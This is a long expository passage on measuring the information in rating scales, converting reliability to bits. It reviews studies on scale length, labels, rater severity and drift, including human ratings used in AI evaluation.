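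Extra attributes can help people identify an item even when the attributes all vary together. Charles Eriksen measured about 2.7 bits on average when squares varied only in size, only in brightness or only in hue. When all three varied together, so that the largest square always had the same brightness and hue, people had three cues for recognising each square and transmitted 4.1 bits.

### From tones to rating scales

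In 1954 the psychologist A. W. Bendig applied the calculation to opinions by having 236 people rate 20 foods on scales with 2, 3, 5, 7 or 9 points. Transmitted information rose with the logarithm of the number of points and stayed at a roughly constant fraction of the maximum possible. In 1960 Garner argued that a scale might need more than 20 categories to deliver the most information.

Both results seem to conflict with a limit of about seven levels, partly because 2.5 bits is read as "six categories are enough". Six categories deliver 2.5 bits only if the rater never makes a mistake and uses every category about equally often. Suppose a rater forms a continuous impression that carries 2.5 bits about the true score, which under the normal model means a reliability of 0.97. With well-placed cut points, a seven-point scale then delivers at least 1.88 bits, a ten-point scale 2.11 and a 20-point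 scale 2.37. A rater this reliable benefits from 20 points, while the less reliable raters in the earlier table gain little beyond five.

Foods also differ from tones in that they vary in taste, texture, smell and familiarity. Eriksen's squares show that people can place an item more precisely when several of its attributes vary together. The limit for a single physical attribute therefore need not apply to an overall opinion of a complex item.

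Pooling raters can raise or lower the measured number of bits, which makes comparisons harder. If each of Bendig's raters scored each food once, the calculation has to combine many people in one table. The figure then reflects only the opinions raters share about the foods, and it is lower because lasting differences in taste count as noise. Averaging scores over many raters raises the figure, because an average can distinguish levels that no single rater could report.

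Medo and Wakeling (2010), in *The effect of discrete vs. continuous-valued ratings on reputation and ranking systems*, quantify how slightly inconsistent raters can make up for a short scale. If an item's true quality is 3.4 stars, raters who made no errors would all give it 3. If their impressions vary by up to half a star in either direction, 60% give 3 stars and 40% give 4, so the average is exactly 3.4.

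Medo and Wakeling simulated 1,000 users and 1,000 items, with each user rating about a tenth of the items. On a five-point scale, some user error made the estimates of quality more accurate, and only larger errors made them worse. They also compared plain averaging with algorithms that give more weight to users who agree with the consensus. Plain averaging gained little from longer scales. The algorithm that penalised disagreement most harshly kept improving as the scale approached 20 points, because a finer scale helped it find the few nearly error-free users. When the simulation contained no such users, that algorithm gained almost nothing beyond three points. The simulations assume that each item has one true quality, which is more plausible for appliances than for films.

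### Why small tables give too many bits

Estimates of transmitted information also tend to be too high. Suppose raters ignore the items and choose scores at random. With a finite number of ratings, some items will still receive higher scores than others by luck, and the calculation counts those differences as information. The estimate can't fall below zero, so there are no underestimates to offset these overestimates.

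Kluver and colleagues, who studied film ratings, cite a 1955 note by George Miller on this bias. For a table of items against scores, the standard approximation is

excess bits ≈ (number of items − 1)(K − 1) / (2 N ln 2)

where N is the number of ratings in the table. The excess grows with the length of the scale. For 500 ratings of 20 items it is:

| Scale points K | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
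| Approximate excess, in bits | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The approximation is rough at 20 points, where the average cell contains little more than one rating. Even so, it is clear that longer scales will look better than they are if a researcher collects the same number of ratings on each scale and doesn't correct for the bias.

This probably explains only part of Bendig's result. If the 236 raters were spread evenly over the five scales, each table held about 940 ratings, and the excess was about 0.01 bits on the two-point scale and 0.12 bits on the nine-point scale. But a constant fraction of the ceiling is still more than the normal model allows. At a reliability of 0.6, for example, the model's minimum falls from 35% of the ceiling on the two-point scale to 20% on the nine-point scale.

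### Films that people rated twice

Kluver and colleagues used film ratings to measure more directly how many bits a rating gives about an individual rater's preference. They defined a preference as a tendency to behave consistently as if one placed a value on something. They were studying recommender systems, which use people's ratings to suggest other things they might like. Inconsistent ratings limit how well any such system can predict.

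They measured the lower bound from the earlier derivation, which is the mutual information between two ratings of the same film by the same user. The data came from *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003), which studied whether recommender systems change their users' opinions. It compared three scales: thumbs up or down, a six-point scale from −3 to +3 with no zero, and a ten-point scale of up to five stars in half-star steps.

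| Scale | Bits between two ratings | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.423 | 42% |
| 6 points | 0.825 | 32% |
| 10 points | 0.813 | 24% |

Going from two points to six nearly doubled the information, but going from six to ten added none. Unlike in Bendig's experiment, the information fell steadily as a share of the ceiling as the scales got longer. The 0.012-bit difference between the six-point and ten-point scales is too small to show that the shorter one is better, especially as the scales also differed in format. The −3 to +3 scale requires users to choose a negative or positive rating, while the star scale lets them choose one in the middle.

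If a user gives thumbs up to half of all films and gives the same answer in both rounds for about 86% of films, the two rounds of ratings share 0.423 bits. For the six-point scale, the normal formula converts 0.825 bits to a correlation of 0.83 between the two ratings, and then to 1.26 bits about the user's own stable opinion. Neither figure is about a quality that different users would agree on.

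Some of the information may be about the user rather than the film. Generous users give high scores both times, and this alone makes the two rounds of ratings agree. *Information based clustering* gives an idea of how large this effect could be. It covers the 500 most-rated films in the EachMovie dataset, which also used a six-point scale. Ratings of two different films by the same viewers shared 0.052 bits on average and 0.89 bits at most. Under the normal formula, 0.052 bits corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26. If all of that came from differences in how severely users rate, and users in the re-rating data differed as much, removing the effect would reduce the 0.825 bits to about 0.63. That figure is probably too low, since people who like one film may also like another for reasons of taste.

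Both assumptions behind the lower bound may not fully hold for film ratings, because users may remember their first rating or change their mind about the film. Users who see the system's prediction both times might also lean towards it, which would make their ratings agree for reasons unrelated to their own opinion.

Kluver and colleagues described an experiment that would compare scales properly. Users would be split between rating interfaces and rate the same set of films twice, some time apart, so that the bits from each interface could be compared. In 2012 they noted that no one had run this experiment, but they explored the question in a computational model. In the model, the bits per rating rose with the number of rating options and then levelled off. More noise in the ratings lowered that plateau, and a larger number of distinct preferences raised it.

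### Bits per second

A longer scale may deliver more bits per rating but take longer to use. Kluver and colleagues therefore multiplied bits per rating by ratings per second. They estimated 0.108 bits per second for the two-point scale and 0.188, or 74% more, for the ten-point scale.

The times came from a separate experiment, reported in *Rating* (Sparling and Sen, 2011). In it, 348 people gave 12,847 ratings to films and product reviews online, using four different controls.

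| Seconds per item | "Like" button | Thumbs up or down | Five stars | 100-point slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 3.12 | 3.91 | 4.09 | 5.13 |
| Product reviews | 13.59 | 15.47 | 16.39 | 17.06 |

Dividing 0.423 bits by 3.91 seconds gives the figure for the two-point scale. Sparling and Sen did not time a ten-point scale. The published figure for ten points implies 4.33 seconds per rating, which lies between the times for five stars and for the slider. So the comparison combines re-ratings from one group of people with times from another, and the ten-point time is an interpolation.

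The times are also per item on the page, including films people skipped because they hadn't seen them. People rated 74% of items with thumbs, 70% with stars and 68% with the slider. Allowing for the skipped items reduces the advantage of the ten-point scale from 74% to a little over 60%.

That advantage is still large, mainly because choosing a score takes so little time. Moving from thumbs to ten points adds about 0.4 seconds and about 0.4 bits per rating. If a rater spends several minutes on each response, the extra time is negligible, and the ten-point scale delivers about 92% more bits per second, the same as its advantage per rating. This assumes that the bits per rating would be similar for such items, which nobody has shown.

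Ratings in the middle of a scale generally took longer than ratings at the ends. For product reviews, a three-star rating took about 2.5 seconds longer than a one-star rating. Sparling and Sen found that people read more quickly before giving an extreme score, perhaps because they had already made up their minds. To see whether finer scales also took more concentration, they asked people to click a button whenever it turned red while they were rating. Reaction times were slightly shorter with the "like" button but did not differ reliably among the other three controls. People preferred the five-star scale, with a mean satisfaction of 4.17 out of 5, against 3.48 for thumbs and 2.56 for the slider.

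### What survives in a prediction

A recommender system uses the ratings it collects to predict others, so Kluver and colleagues also measured the information in its predictions. They used Jester, a dataset of joke ratings, and varied both the input rating scale and the output prediction scale from 2 points to 100. They computed the mutual information between a prediction and the user's actual rating, which is a lower bound on the information the prediction contains about the user's preference.

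The results stayed below about 0.25 bits. Finer predictions carried more information, up to a limit set by the scale of the input ratings. Predictions carried the most information when the scale had ten points. The researchers concluded that thumbs up or down is quicker for users but makes the resulting predictions less informative.

If the researchers produced the shorter scales by rounding the same ratings, the ten-point versions can't have contained more information than the 100-point ones. The advantage of ten points over 100 must then have arisen because the prediction algorithm made better use of the coarser ratings, or because the estimates varied by chance. A different algorithm might work better with a different scale.

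### How many likes a star rating is worth

When answering is voluntary, a longer scale can reduce the number of people who respond. Hu, Ahn and Jasin (2026) built a model that accounts for this in *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes*. In the model, a company asks a sample of its customers to rate products, such as meal-kit recipes, then chooses a few to send to all of them. The company wants to know each product's average value across customers, so the relevant information is about a shared quality rather than one person's opinion.

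In the model, each customer's liking for a product is its average value plus a normally distributed personal deviation with a variance of 1. The customer compares that liking with fixed thresholds and reports a score. Hu and colleagues measure the Fisher information (precision, not bits) that the score provides about the product's average value. Seeing a customer's exact liking would provide 1 unit. A like/dislike answer provides

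Fisher information = φ(d)² / (Φ(d)[1 − Φ(d)])

where d is the distance from the threshold to the product's average value, φ(d) is the height of the normal curve at d, and Φ(d) is the share of customers who like the product. The formula gives 0.637 when opinion splits evenly, and less when most customers agree.

They calibrated the model on ratings of 200 films from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and counted four or five stars as a like. For a film near the boundary of the top ten, a rating on the five-star scale provided 0.78 units and a like/dislike answer provided 0.45, so the star rating provided 1.73 times as much. In the model, a value of 0.45 means that about five customers in six like the film, so another like doesn't reveal much. This ratio was 1.83 for choosing the top five films and 1.63 for choosing the top twenty, because the boundary for the top twenty lies closer to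 the threshold between three and four stars.

A factor of 1.73 means that a company needs 1.73 times as many like/dislike answers as star ratings to reach the same precision, not that star ratings give 1.73 times as many bits. Suppose the films' average values have a variance of 1 and each rating provides the same Fisher information for every film. Ten star ratings of a film then give about 1.57 bits about its average value, and ten like/dislike answers give about 1.23. However many ratings the company collects, the gap never exceeds ½ log2(1.73), or 0.40 bits per film.

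Hu and colleagues measure the information near the selection boundary because an error matters only if it changes which products the company selects. In simulations with 1 to 100 ratings per product, this method estimated the loss from wrong selections to within about 7%. Averaging the information over all the values a product might have could misstate that loss by about half.

To compare whole questionnaires, they multiply the relative information factor by the number of questions and by the share of customers who complete the questionnaire. At equal length, the five-point scale is better if it reduces completion by less than about 40%. In one scenario, where a five-point question is only slightly more burdensome than a like/dislike question, three five-point questions score 1.35 and three like/dislike questions score 0.87. In another, the five-point scale scores only 0.50 because it cuts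 completion to a third. The completion rates in both scenarios are assumptions, but the second is based on a Netflix test in which a thumbs prompt drew about three times as many ratings as a five-star prompt.

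## Questionnaire experiments on the number of scale points

Few researchers have measured how many bits scales of different lengths deliver, but many have measured their reliability. They ask the same questions with different numbers of answer options and compare how consistent the answers are, and sometimes how well they predict something else. The formula −½ log2(1 − r) converts a reliability coefficient r to bits. Findings about the best length differ, largely because researchers used coefficients with different definitions of error.

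### One restaurant, eleven scales

In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people, most of them students, to rate a shop or restaurant they knew by answering five questions about things such as promptness and cleanliness. Each person answered all five on eleven scales in random order. Ten of the scales had from 2 to 11 points, and for the remaining one, they wrote a number from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of the 149 filled in the whole questionnaire again.

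The two-point scale's test-retest coefficient of 0.88 converts to −½ log2(1 − 0.88) = ½ × 3.06 = 1.53 bits. The nine-point scale's coefficient of 0.94 converts to −½ log2(1 − 0.94) = ½ × 4.06 = 2.03 bits.

| Scale points | Test-retest reliability | Bits | Estimated reliability of one question | Bits from one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.53 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.42 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
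| 5 | 0.91 | 1.74 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 1.92 | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 2.03 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 1.82 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

A single two-point answer can carry at most 1 bit, not 1.53, so the published coefficients probably describe the total of a person's five answers. Even on the two-point scale, that total has six possible values and can carry up to 2.58 bits.

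The last two columns estimate what one question would deliver, using the coefficient alphas from the same paper. On the seven-point scale, alpha was 0.85, which implies a variance of 15.6 for the five-question total if each question has a variance of 1. A retest correlation of 0.93 means that 7% of this variance is error, or 1.09, which is 0.22 per question. One question's reliability is then 0.78. This assumes that the five errors are independent, so the estimate is too low if, for example, a good mood raises all five answers on the same day.

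The formula also overestimates the information from very short scales. For a two-point answer with a retest correlation of 0.66, it gives 0.78 bits, while the normal model gives about 0.6. The seven-point figure of 1.10 bits is close to the 1.26 bits estimated earlier for films on a six-point scale. In both cases the information is about one person's own stable answer. People rated different shops, so that answer reflects both how good the shop was and how generously the person rates.

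With 129 people, the coefficients are too imprecise to identify the best scale length. For the nine-point scale, the 95% interval for the total is about 1.8 to 2.3 bits. Preston and Colman found that the two-point scale was significantly less reliable than those with 6 to 10 points, and that the 101-point scale was significantly less reliable than those with 8 or 9. The five-point scale did not differ significantly from any other.

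They also correlated each total with an overall rating of the shop from 0 to 100. The correlation was 0.82 to 0.85 for scales of 2 to 4 points and 0.87 to 0.89 for longer ones, but none of these differences was significant. The overall rating came from the same person and the same questionnaire as the total, so the correlation was a weak test of validity.

People rated how well each scale let them express their feelings. The average ratings out of 100 were 18 for the two-point scale, 64 for the five-point scale, 76 for the ten-point scale and 79 for the 101-point scale. Respondents judged the 101-point scale the slowest and hardest to use.

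### The case for few points

In *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?*, Simms, Zelazny and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,358 undergraduates to complete a personality questionnaire with 2 to 11 response options or with a visual analogue scale, a line that people can mark at any point. Each person used only one scale, so answers on one could not influence answers on another. Measurement was less precise with 2 to 5 options, and more than 6 brought no improvement. Correlations with outside criteria did not follow this pattern.

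Simms's explanation, in the University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019), is that people can't make such fine distinctions about themselves. On a nine-point scale, they can't tell "strongly agree" from "very strongly agree," so the extra options add noise.

A later study found even less benefit from extra points. Rakhshani, Donnellan and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Number of Response Options Matter for the BFI-2?*, tested a similar questionnaire on samples of 893 and 1,213 people. Two or three options left more people at the top or bottom of the range, and coefficient alpha was generally lower with fewer options. The differences in alpha disappeared with ordinal alpha, which estimates how consistent people's underlying impressions are before they round them to an option. The number of options had no systematic effect on correlations with other measures.

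Ordinal alpha shows that the short scales didn't make people less consistent, but it doesn't restore the information that rounding removed, so any analysis of the scores themselves still lacks that information.

The best evidence for short scales comes from agree-disagree questions in the European Social Survey. Revilla, Saris and Krosnick (2009), in *Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree-Disagree Scales*, analysed four experiments in 23 countries, with more than 45,000 respondents. Each experiment asked three related questions, for example whether immigration is bad for the economy, for cultural life and for the country as a place to live. About an hour later, randomly chosen groups answered the same questions again, with each group using a different scale.

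Asking several questions with several methods makes it possible to separate an opinion from a habit of using the scale. The model has two steps:

answer = r × true score + error

true score = v × opinion + m × method

The method term represents a person's way of using a particular scale, such as avoiding its ends, and affects all three questions alike. When every variable is standardised, r² is the reliability and v² is what the paper calls validity. Their product, which the paper calls quality, is the share of the variance in answers that comes from the opinion.

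| Scale points | Reliability | Validity | Quality | Bits about the person's true score | Bits about the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.717 | 0.753 | 0.533 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.716 | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 11 | 0.709 | 0.531 | 0.383 | 0.89 | 0.35 |

People were equally consistent on all three scales, but on the longer ones much more of that consistency came from their habits in using the scale. Quality fell as the scale got longer in 82% of within-country comparisons. For questions about immigration's effects, it fell from 0.45 on five points to 0.31 on seven, while for questions about which immigrants to admit, it fell only from 0.50 to 0.46.

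Revilla and colleagues attribute the fall to an extra step in agree-disagree questions, where respondents have to translate their opinion into a level of agreement. For example, a respondent who thinks immigration is extremely bad for the economy may disagree that it is "bad", because the word is too weak. People make this translation in different ways, and more options leave more room for such differences. The researchers expect longer scales to help when the options directly describe what is being rated, say from very bad to very good for the economy. Scores for the helpfulness of an AI response are also direct ratings, so the result may not carry over to them.

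### The case for many points

Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, tested 3,434 Taiwanese pupils in their early teens with a career-interest questionnaire that had ten questions on each of six types of interest. Pupils answered by moving an icon along a scale, which came in ten formats, from 5 points to a continuous line. The researchers assigned whole classes to eight groups. Each group answered the same questions in two or three formats in one session, and shared a format with the next group so that the groups' results could be linked.

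Averaging the published reliabilities over the six types of interest gives these figures for a ten-question score:

| Format | 5 points | 7 points | 9 points | 20 points | 101 points | Continuous line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Bits about the pupil's answers in that session | 0.93 | 1.18 | 1.29 | 1.27 | 1.47 | 1.55 |

The gains slowed at about 7.6 points, but the finest formats still scored highest. Yang and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated continuous scales by grouping the answers into categories before analysing them.

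The rise in reliability from 5 to 9 points is convincing because the same 371 pupils used all three scales. The rise from 20 to 101 points is harder to interpret. Reliability was almost flat between 9 and 20 points, then increased in data that came partly from different classes. Those classes may have had more varied interests, which would raise reliability on any scale, although the researchers did check that groups sharing a format had similar variances.

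Long scales also did well in an experiment on single questions. For *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment*, Haslbeck, Jover Martínez and colleagues (2025) asked students about 14 moods and sensations on their phones, six times a day for two weeks. They randomly assigned each student to a seven-point scale (63 analysed) or a slider from 0 to 100 (56 analysed). They correlated the students' average ratings with four scores for psychological symptoms from an earlier questionnaire. On average, these correlations were 44% to 147% larger in the slider group, depending on the symptom score. A survey took about as long with the slider (137 seconds) as with seven points (135 seconds).

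The slider's finer steps don't seem to explain its apparent advantage. When Haslbeck and colleagues rounded the slider answers to seven points, the rounding explained none of the difference in these correlations. Other differences between the formats may have mattered. For instance, the seven options ran down the screen while the slider ran across it, and the slider group chose exact zero less often. Chance may also have contributed, since all 14 averages came from the same 119 people and so are not independent comparisons.

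### Consistency within a session and over time

Some of the conflict is between coefficient alpha and test-retest reliability. In Preston and Colman's data, alpha was 0.85 on both the nine-point and 101-point scales, while test-retest reliability fell from 0.94 on the former to 0.90 on the latter. Alpha can rise with the number of scale points because a person's way of using the scale affects every answer in a sitting, and alpha includes this effect in the true score.

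The European data show how large this effect could be. Revilla and colleagues give an example in which two opinions correlate at 0.4. The answers would correlate at 0.39 on the five-point scale, with 0.18 of that coming from method, and at 0.48 on the seven-point scale, with 0.32 coming from method. Ten questions with these correlations would have an alpha of 0.86 on the five-point scale and 0.90 on the seven-point scale. The seven-point scale would look more reliable, although each answer would contain less information about the opinion. This effect could also explain some of the increase among the Taiwanese pupils, since all their reliabilities come from single sessions.

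Retests can mislead too, because respondents may remember their first answer. *Designing Response Scales in an Applied Setting*, by Davis, Wellens and DeMaio, describes a telephone experiment with 300 people that repeated questions after only 11 or 12 others. Four-point scales were as reliable as five- or six-point scales. Revilla and colleagues cite research suggesting that memory has little influence after about 20 minutes, so many respondents in the experiment could have been repeating remembered answers. Memory may also raise the measured reliability of short scales more than that of long ones, since "agree" is easier to recall than 73.

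Over months or years, the opposite problem arises. People change their minds, and a simple retest correlation counts the change as error. Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick addressed this in 1991 with panel surveys, which question the same people several times. They used a quasi-simplex model, in which each wave's true score depends on the previous one. With three waves and equal reliability at each, the estimate is

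reliability = (correlation of waves 1 and 2 × correlation of waves 2 and 3) / correlation of waves 1 and 3

Random error lowers all three correlations by the same factor, while real change accumulates and lowers the correlation between the first and third waves most. Suppose neighbouring waves correlate at 0.6 and the first and third at 0.5. The reliability is then 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.72, which corresponds to 0.92 bits about the person's opinion at the time. Treating 0.6 as the reliability would give only 0.66 bits. As Revilla and colleagues point out, this method can't separate an opinion from a lasting habit of using the scale, so it estimates reliability but not validity.

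### Labels on the points

Short scales often have a verbal label on every point, while long ones usually have labels only at the ends. Experiments that compare them may therefore measure the effect of labels. In the European Social Survey, every point on the five-point scales had a label, but the seven-point and eleven-point scales had labels only at the ends. The seven-point and eleven-point scales, the only two lengths labelled the same way, did not differ significantly in quality.

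In a 2004 experiment with 1,247 college students, Li-Jen Weng independently varied the number of scale points, from 3 to 9, and whether every point was labelled or only the ends. Scales with few points tended to be less reliable, especially on retest, and labelling every point tended to raise test-retest reliability.

In Alwin and Krosnick's panel estimates, too, seven-point scales with a label on every point were more reliable on average than those with labels only at the ends. But Alwin found no such difference in 1997 using a method like the one applied to the European data, and Frank Andrews found in 1984 that full labels lowered reliability.

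How well the labels are worded may explain some of these contradictions. In the telephone experiment by Davis and colleagues, full labels made answers to 7 of 10 agree-disagree questions more consistent, but only among people with at least some college. They made answers to 3 of 6 questions about importance less consistent, but only among people with less education. The labels on the importance questions included "not too important", "somewhat important" and "important", which the researchers suspected were wordy and hard to use.

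Revilla and colleagues tried to correct for labels using average effects from earlier research. They estimated that labelling all seven points would raise quality from 0.394 to 0.424, or from 0.36 to 0.40 bits about the opinion, still well below the five-point scale's 0.55 bits. However, they concede that labels could explain the whole gap, because the correction relies on averages over other questions.

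### Single questions and long tests

Most questionnaire studies report the reliability of a total over many questions, which understates how much the number of scale points matters. Yang and colleagues also simulated tests of different lengths. With 11 questions and 200 people, reliability rose from 0.810 on a three-point scale to 0.856 on a continuous one. With 61 questions, it rose only from 0.967 to 0.977. They concluded that short tests benefit more from fine scales.

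Measured in bits, short tests no longer gain more than long ones. The gain in information about a person's position on the trait is 0.20 bits for the 11-question test and 0.26 bits for the 61-question test. Reliability can't exceed 1, so the same gain in information raises it less as it approaches that limit. A rise from 0.967 to 0.977, which a study might report as "no meaningful difference", represents about as much extra information as a clear improvement from 0.81 to 0.86.

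Rounding also affects totals less than single ratings, because someone who answers 30 questions on a short scale will round some answers up and others down, and many of the errors cancel. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, simulated 30-question tests with 2 to 9 options and found an optimum between 4 and 7 options, with hardly any improvement beyond that. Because the tests had 30 questions, the result is less informative about how finely to grade one response.

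### Does a longer scale make raters less accurate?

Simulations usually assume that a person's impression is equally accurate whatever the scale. Under that assumption, extra points may not help, but they can't do harm. Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025) dropped this assumption in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*. They simulated true scores with a standard deviation of 1, added random error, and divided the results into categories.

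When error stayed constant, adding scale points improved recovery of the true scores until accuracy levelled off somewhere between five and ten points. When error grew with the number of points, accuracy peaked and then fell. The peak was at seven points if error grew slowly, five if it grew faster and four if it grew fastest.

These optima follow from the assumption that error grows steeply with the number of scale points. In the fastest condition, the standard deviation of the error rises from 0.2 on a two-point scale to 2.0 on a 20-point scale. The information that the impression holds about the true score, before any rounding, therefore falls from 2.35 bits to 0.16. In the slowest condition, it falls from 4.32 bits to 1.16. A person who can sort items into four groups can also do so on a 20-point scale, by using only four of its points. The simulated decline would occur only if the longer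 scale made people much worse at judging.

Preston and Colman's data suggest a much smaller effect. The single-question estimates in the first table imply that the standard deviation of the error was about 0.48 times that of the true scores on nine points and 0.67 times on 101 points. If error kept growing at even the slowest simulated rate, the ratio would reach 2.5 at 101 points, and reliability would be about 0.14 instead of 0.69. In the Taiwanese data, average reliability fell from 0.83 on 11 points to 0.81 on 13, but it was highest on the 101-point scale and the continuous line. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their optima depend heavily on how they made error increase. Their warning that converting a short scale to 0-100 would drastically reduce reliability goes further than these experiments support.

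### Merging categories after the fact

Researchers can also collect answers on a longer scale and merge points that respondents don't distinguish. This is common in Rasch analysis, a form of item response theory in which the chance of each answer depends on how far the person's position on a trait is from the question's. If a scale point is never the most likely answer, whatever the person's position, analysts often merge it with a neighbouring point.

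Stone and Wright (1994), in *Maximizing rating scale information*, give the example of a questionnaire about fears with five options, "not at all", "a little", "somewhat", "more" and "a lot". They merged adjacent options in different ways and compared how well each version separated the respondents statistically. The best version kept the first two options and merged the other three. One of the two-category versions did almost as well as the original five options.

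Merging scale points can't add information, but it can raise a reliability coefficient. Suppose a third of people have no fear and always answer 1, a third have a little and always answer 2, and a third have a lot and choose at random among 3, 4 and 5. The five-point scores have a reliability of 0.875, since the random choices count as error. Merging the top three points raises the reliability to 1, but both versions carry the same 1.58 bits about which group a person belongs to.

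The merged scores are more useful to anyone who averages them or feeds them into a model that treats them as numbers. Simms is right that indistinguishable options add noise to an average, but they don't remove any information from the answers.

If an analyst tries every grouping and keeps the best one, that grouping may score best partly by chance, so it needs testing on new answers. Respondents may also answer differently if the next questionnaire offers only the three merged options. For example, someone who would have answered "somewhat" might choose "a little" when the only stronger option is "a lot".

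## Differences and drift between raters in operational scoring

In most questionnaire experiments, people report on themselves or on something they know well. Examination boards, employers and companies that test AI systems have many raters score other people's work, often with only one rater per item. Each score then depends partly on who gave it and when.

### Splitting the variance of ratings

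Suppose a large pool of raters scores a set of essays. A simple model of each score is

score = overall average + quality + severity + taste + occasion

Quality is how far an essay's average score, over all raters and many occasions, lies above or below the overall average. Severity raises or lowers all of a rater's scores. Taste is one rater's lasting disagreement with the others about a particular essay. Occasion is whatever would change if the same rater scored the same essay again, including the effects of tiredness, carelessness and drift. If these four parts of a score vary independently, their variances add up to the variance of the scores. In this invented example, quality accounts for 40% of that variance, severity for 10%, taste for 20% and occasion for 30%.

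These ratings have at least three different reliabilities:

| Coefficient | Calculation | Reliability | Bits from one rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest reliability of one rater | (40 + 20) / (40 + 20 + 30) | 0.67 | 0.79 about that rater's own stable opinion |
| Absolute agreement across raters | 40 / 100 | 0.40 | 0.37 about shared quality |
| Agreement after removing severity | 40 / 90 | 0.44 | 0.42 about shared quality |

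All three figures describe the same ratings. Severity drops out of the retest figure because it shifts all of one rater's scores equally, leaving the differences between them unchanged. A rater's taste counts as signal when measuring that rater's opinion, but as error when measuring shared quality. A project that reports only the retest figure would therefore seem to get more than twice as many bits as its ratings contain about shared quality.

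Removing severity adds only 0.05 bits here, because taste and occasion together contribute five times as much variance as severity does. Making raters more consistent would help more, but even if the occasion share fell to zero, a rating with severity removed would give only 0.79 bits about shared quality, because differences in taste would remain.

In job appraisal, too, raters agree with themselves more than with each other. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996), a meta-analysis, found this in every comparison. The mean inter-rater reliability of supervisors' ratings of overall performance was 0.52, which means a rating carries 0.53 bits of information about the view of an employee that supervisors share. Supervisors may agree less with each other partly because they see different parts of an employee's work.

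The meta-analysis warns against using the within-rater coefficient to correct for measurement error. Suppose an aptitude test correlates at 0.30 with supervisors' ratings. The usual correction divides this by the square root of the reliability, which gives 0.42 if the reliability is 0.52. With a within-rater reliability of, say, 0.80, the result would be only 0.34, and the test would look less useful than it is.

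Raters agree much better when they read the same document and follow a marking scheme. *Marker effects and examination reliability* (Baird, Hayes and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which 40 markers each marked 30 candidates' answers to three history essay questions. Differences between candidates accounted for just over 60% of the variance in marks. About 15% arose because candidates did better on some questions than on others, and 3% because some questions were harder. Marker severity accounted for 5%, and markers' particular reactions to candidates and to questions for 2% each. The remaining 13% or so was unexplained.

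If the quality of an answer includes everything due to the candidate and the question, it accounts for about 78% of the variance, and one mark gives about 1.1 bits about the quality that markers share. With one marker, a candidate's total over the three questions had a predicted reliability of 0.86, which gives 1.42 bits about the candidate's general standard in history. The 95% interval around a total was still about 9 marks either way, spanning 24% of the mark scale in total.

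### Severity and central tendency

Differences in severity can make raters who partly agree seem to disagree completely. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative decisions in teams, four raters scored 148 submissions. The raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient that here counted differences in severity as error, was close to zero. Yet the raters' scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55, which converts to 0.31 to 0.58 bits per rater about the quality they agreed on. Every rater scored every submission, so differences in severity affected all teams equally and cancelled out when teams were compared.

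Most programmes lack the resources for that design. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent. Trained reviewers scored each recording on nine aspects of the agent's performance, and the study averaged these scores into an index. Two reviewers who scored recordings from the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the index. A recording's batch explained 1.4% of the variance in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%.

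The gap between the reviewers varied with what they were judging. The stricter reviewer scored the agent's response delays 1.40 standard deviations lower than the other reviewer, but the structure of its conversations only 0.13 lower. The two agreed about whether the video had frozen, and differed most where they had to judge degree, such as how long a pause is too long. The reviewer who was stricter on the index was nevertheless less likely to report a critical failure. Subtracting one severity figure from all of a reviewer's scores would therefore leave errors in the scores for individual attributes.

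Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use. A rater with central tendency, or centrality, avoids the ends. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) gives the example of a rater who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale. Such a rater can deliver at most 1.58 bits per rating, compared with 2.81 for the full scale. Stretching those three scores to match other raters' averages and spread doesn't recover distinctions the rater never recorded.

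### What scoring programmes found about drift

Average drift is usually small. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report on an English writing test for schools in England, compared markers' scores with marks set by an expert panel. Most changes over the marking period were not statistically significant. On the shorter writing task, experienced markers began 0.4 marks stricter than the panel, and new markers 0.9 marks stricter. By the fifth check, experienced markers had become more lenient by about a quarter of a mark and new markers by about half a mark, which brought both groups closer to the panel. The markers knew they could lose their jobs over these checks, so they may have marked them more carefully than ordinary scripts.

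A large testing programme in several US states had similar results. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports stable scoring in mathematics, slightly increasing severity on short English answers, and mixed changes on essays. The cumulative effect on a student's result was less than one point, on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points.

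Individual raters can change more than their average does. In a 2000 study by Peter Congdon and Joy McQueen, summarised by Baird and colleagues, raters scored the writing of 8,285 primary-school pupils over about a week. Nine raters became stricter and one became more lenient. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011), a large study of national curriculum tests, found no overall trend in severity but large fluctuations within individual raters.

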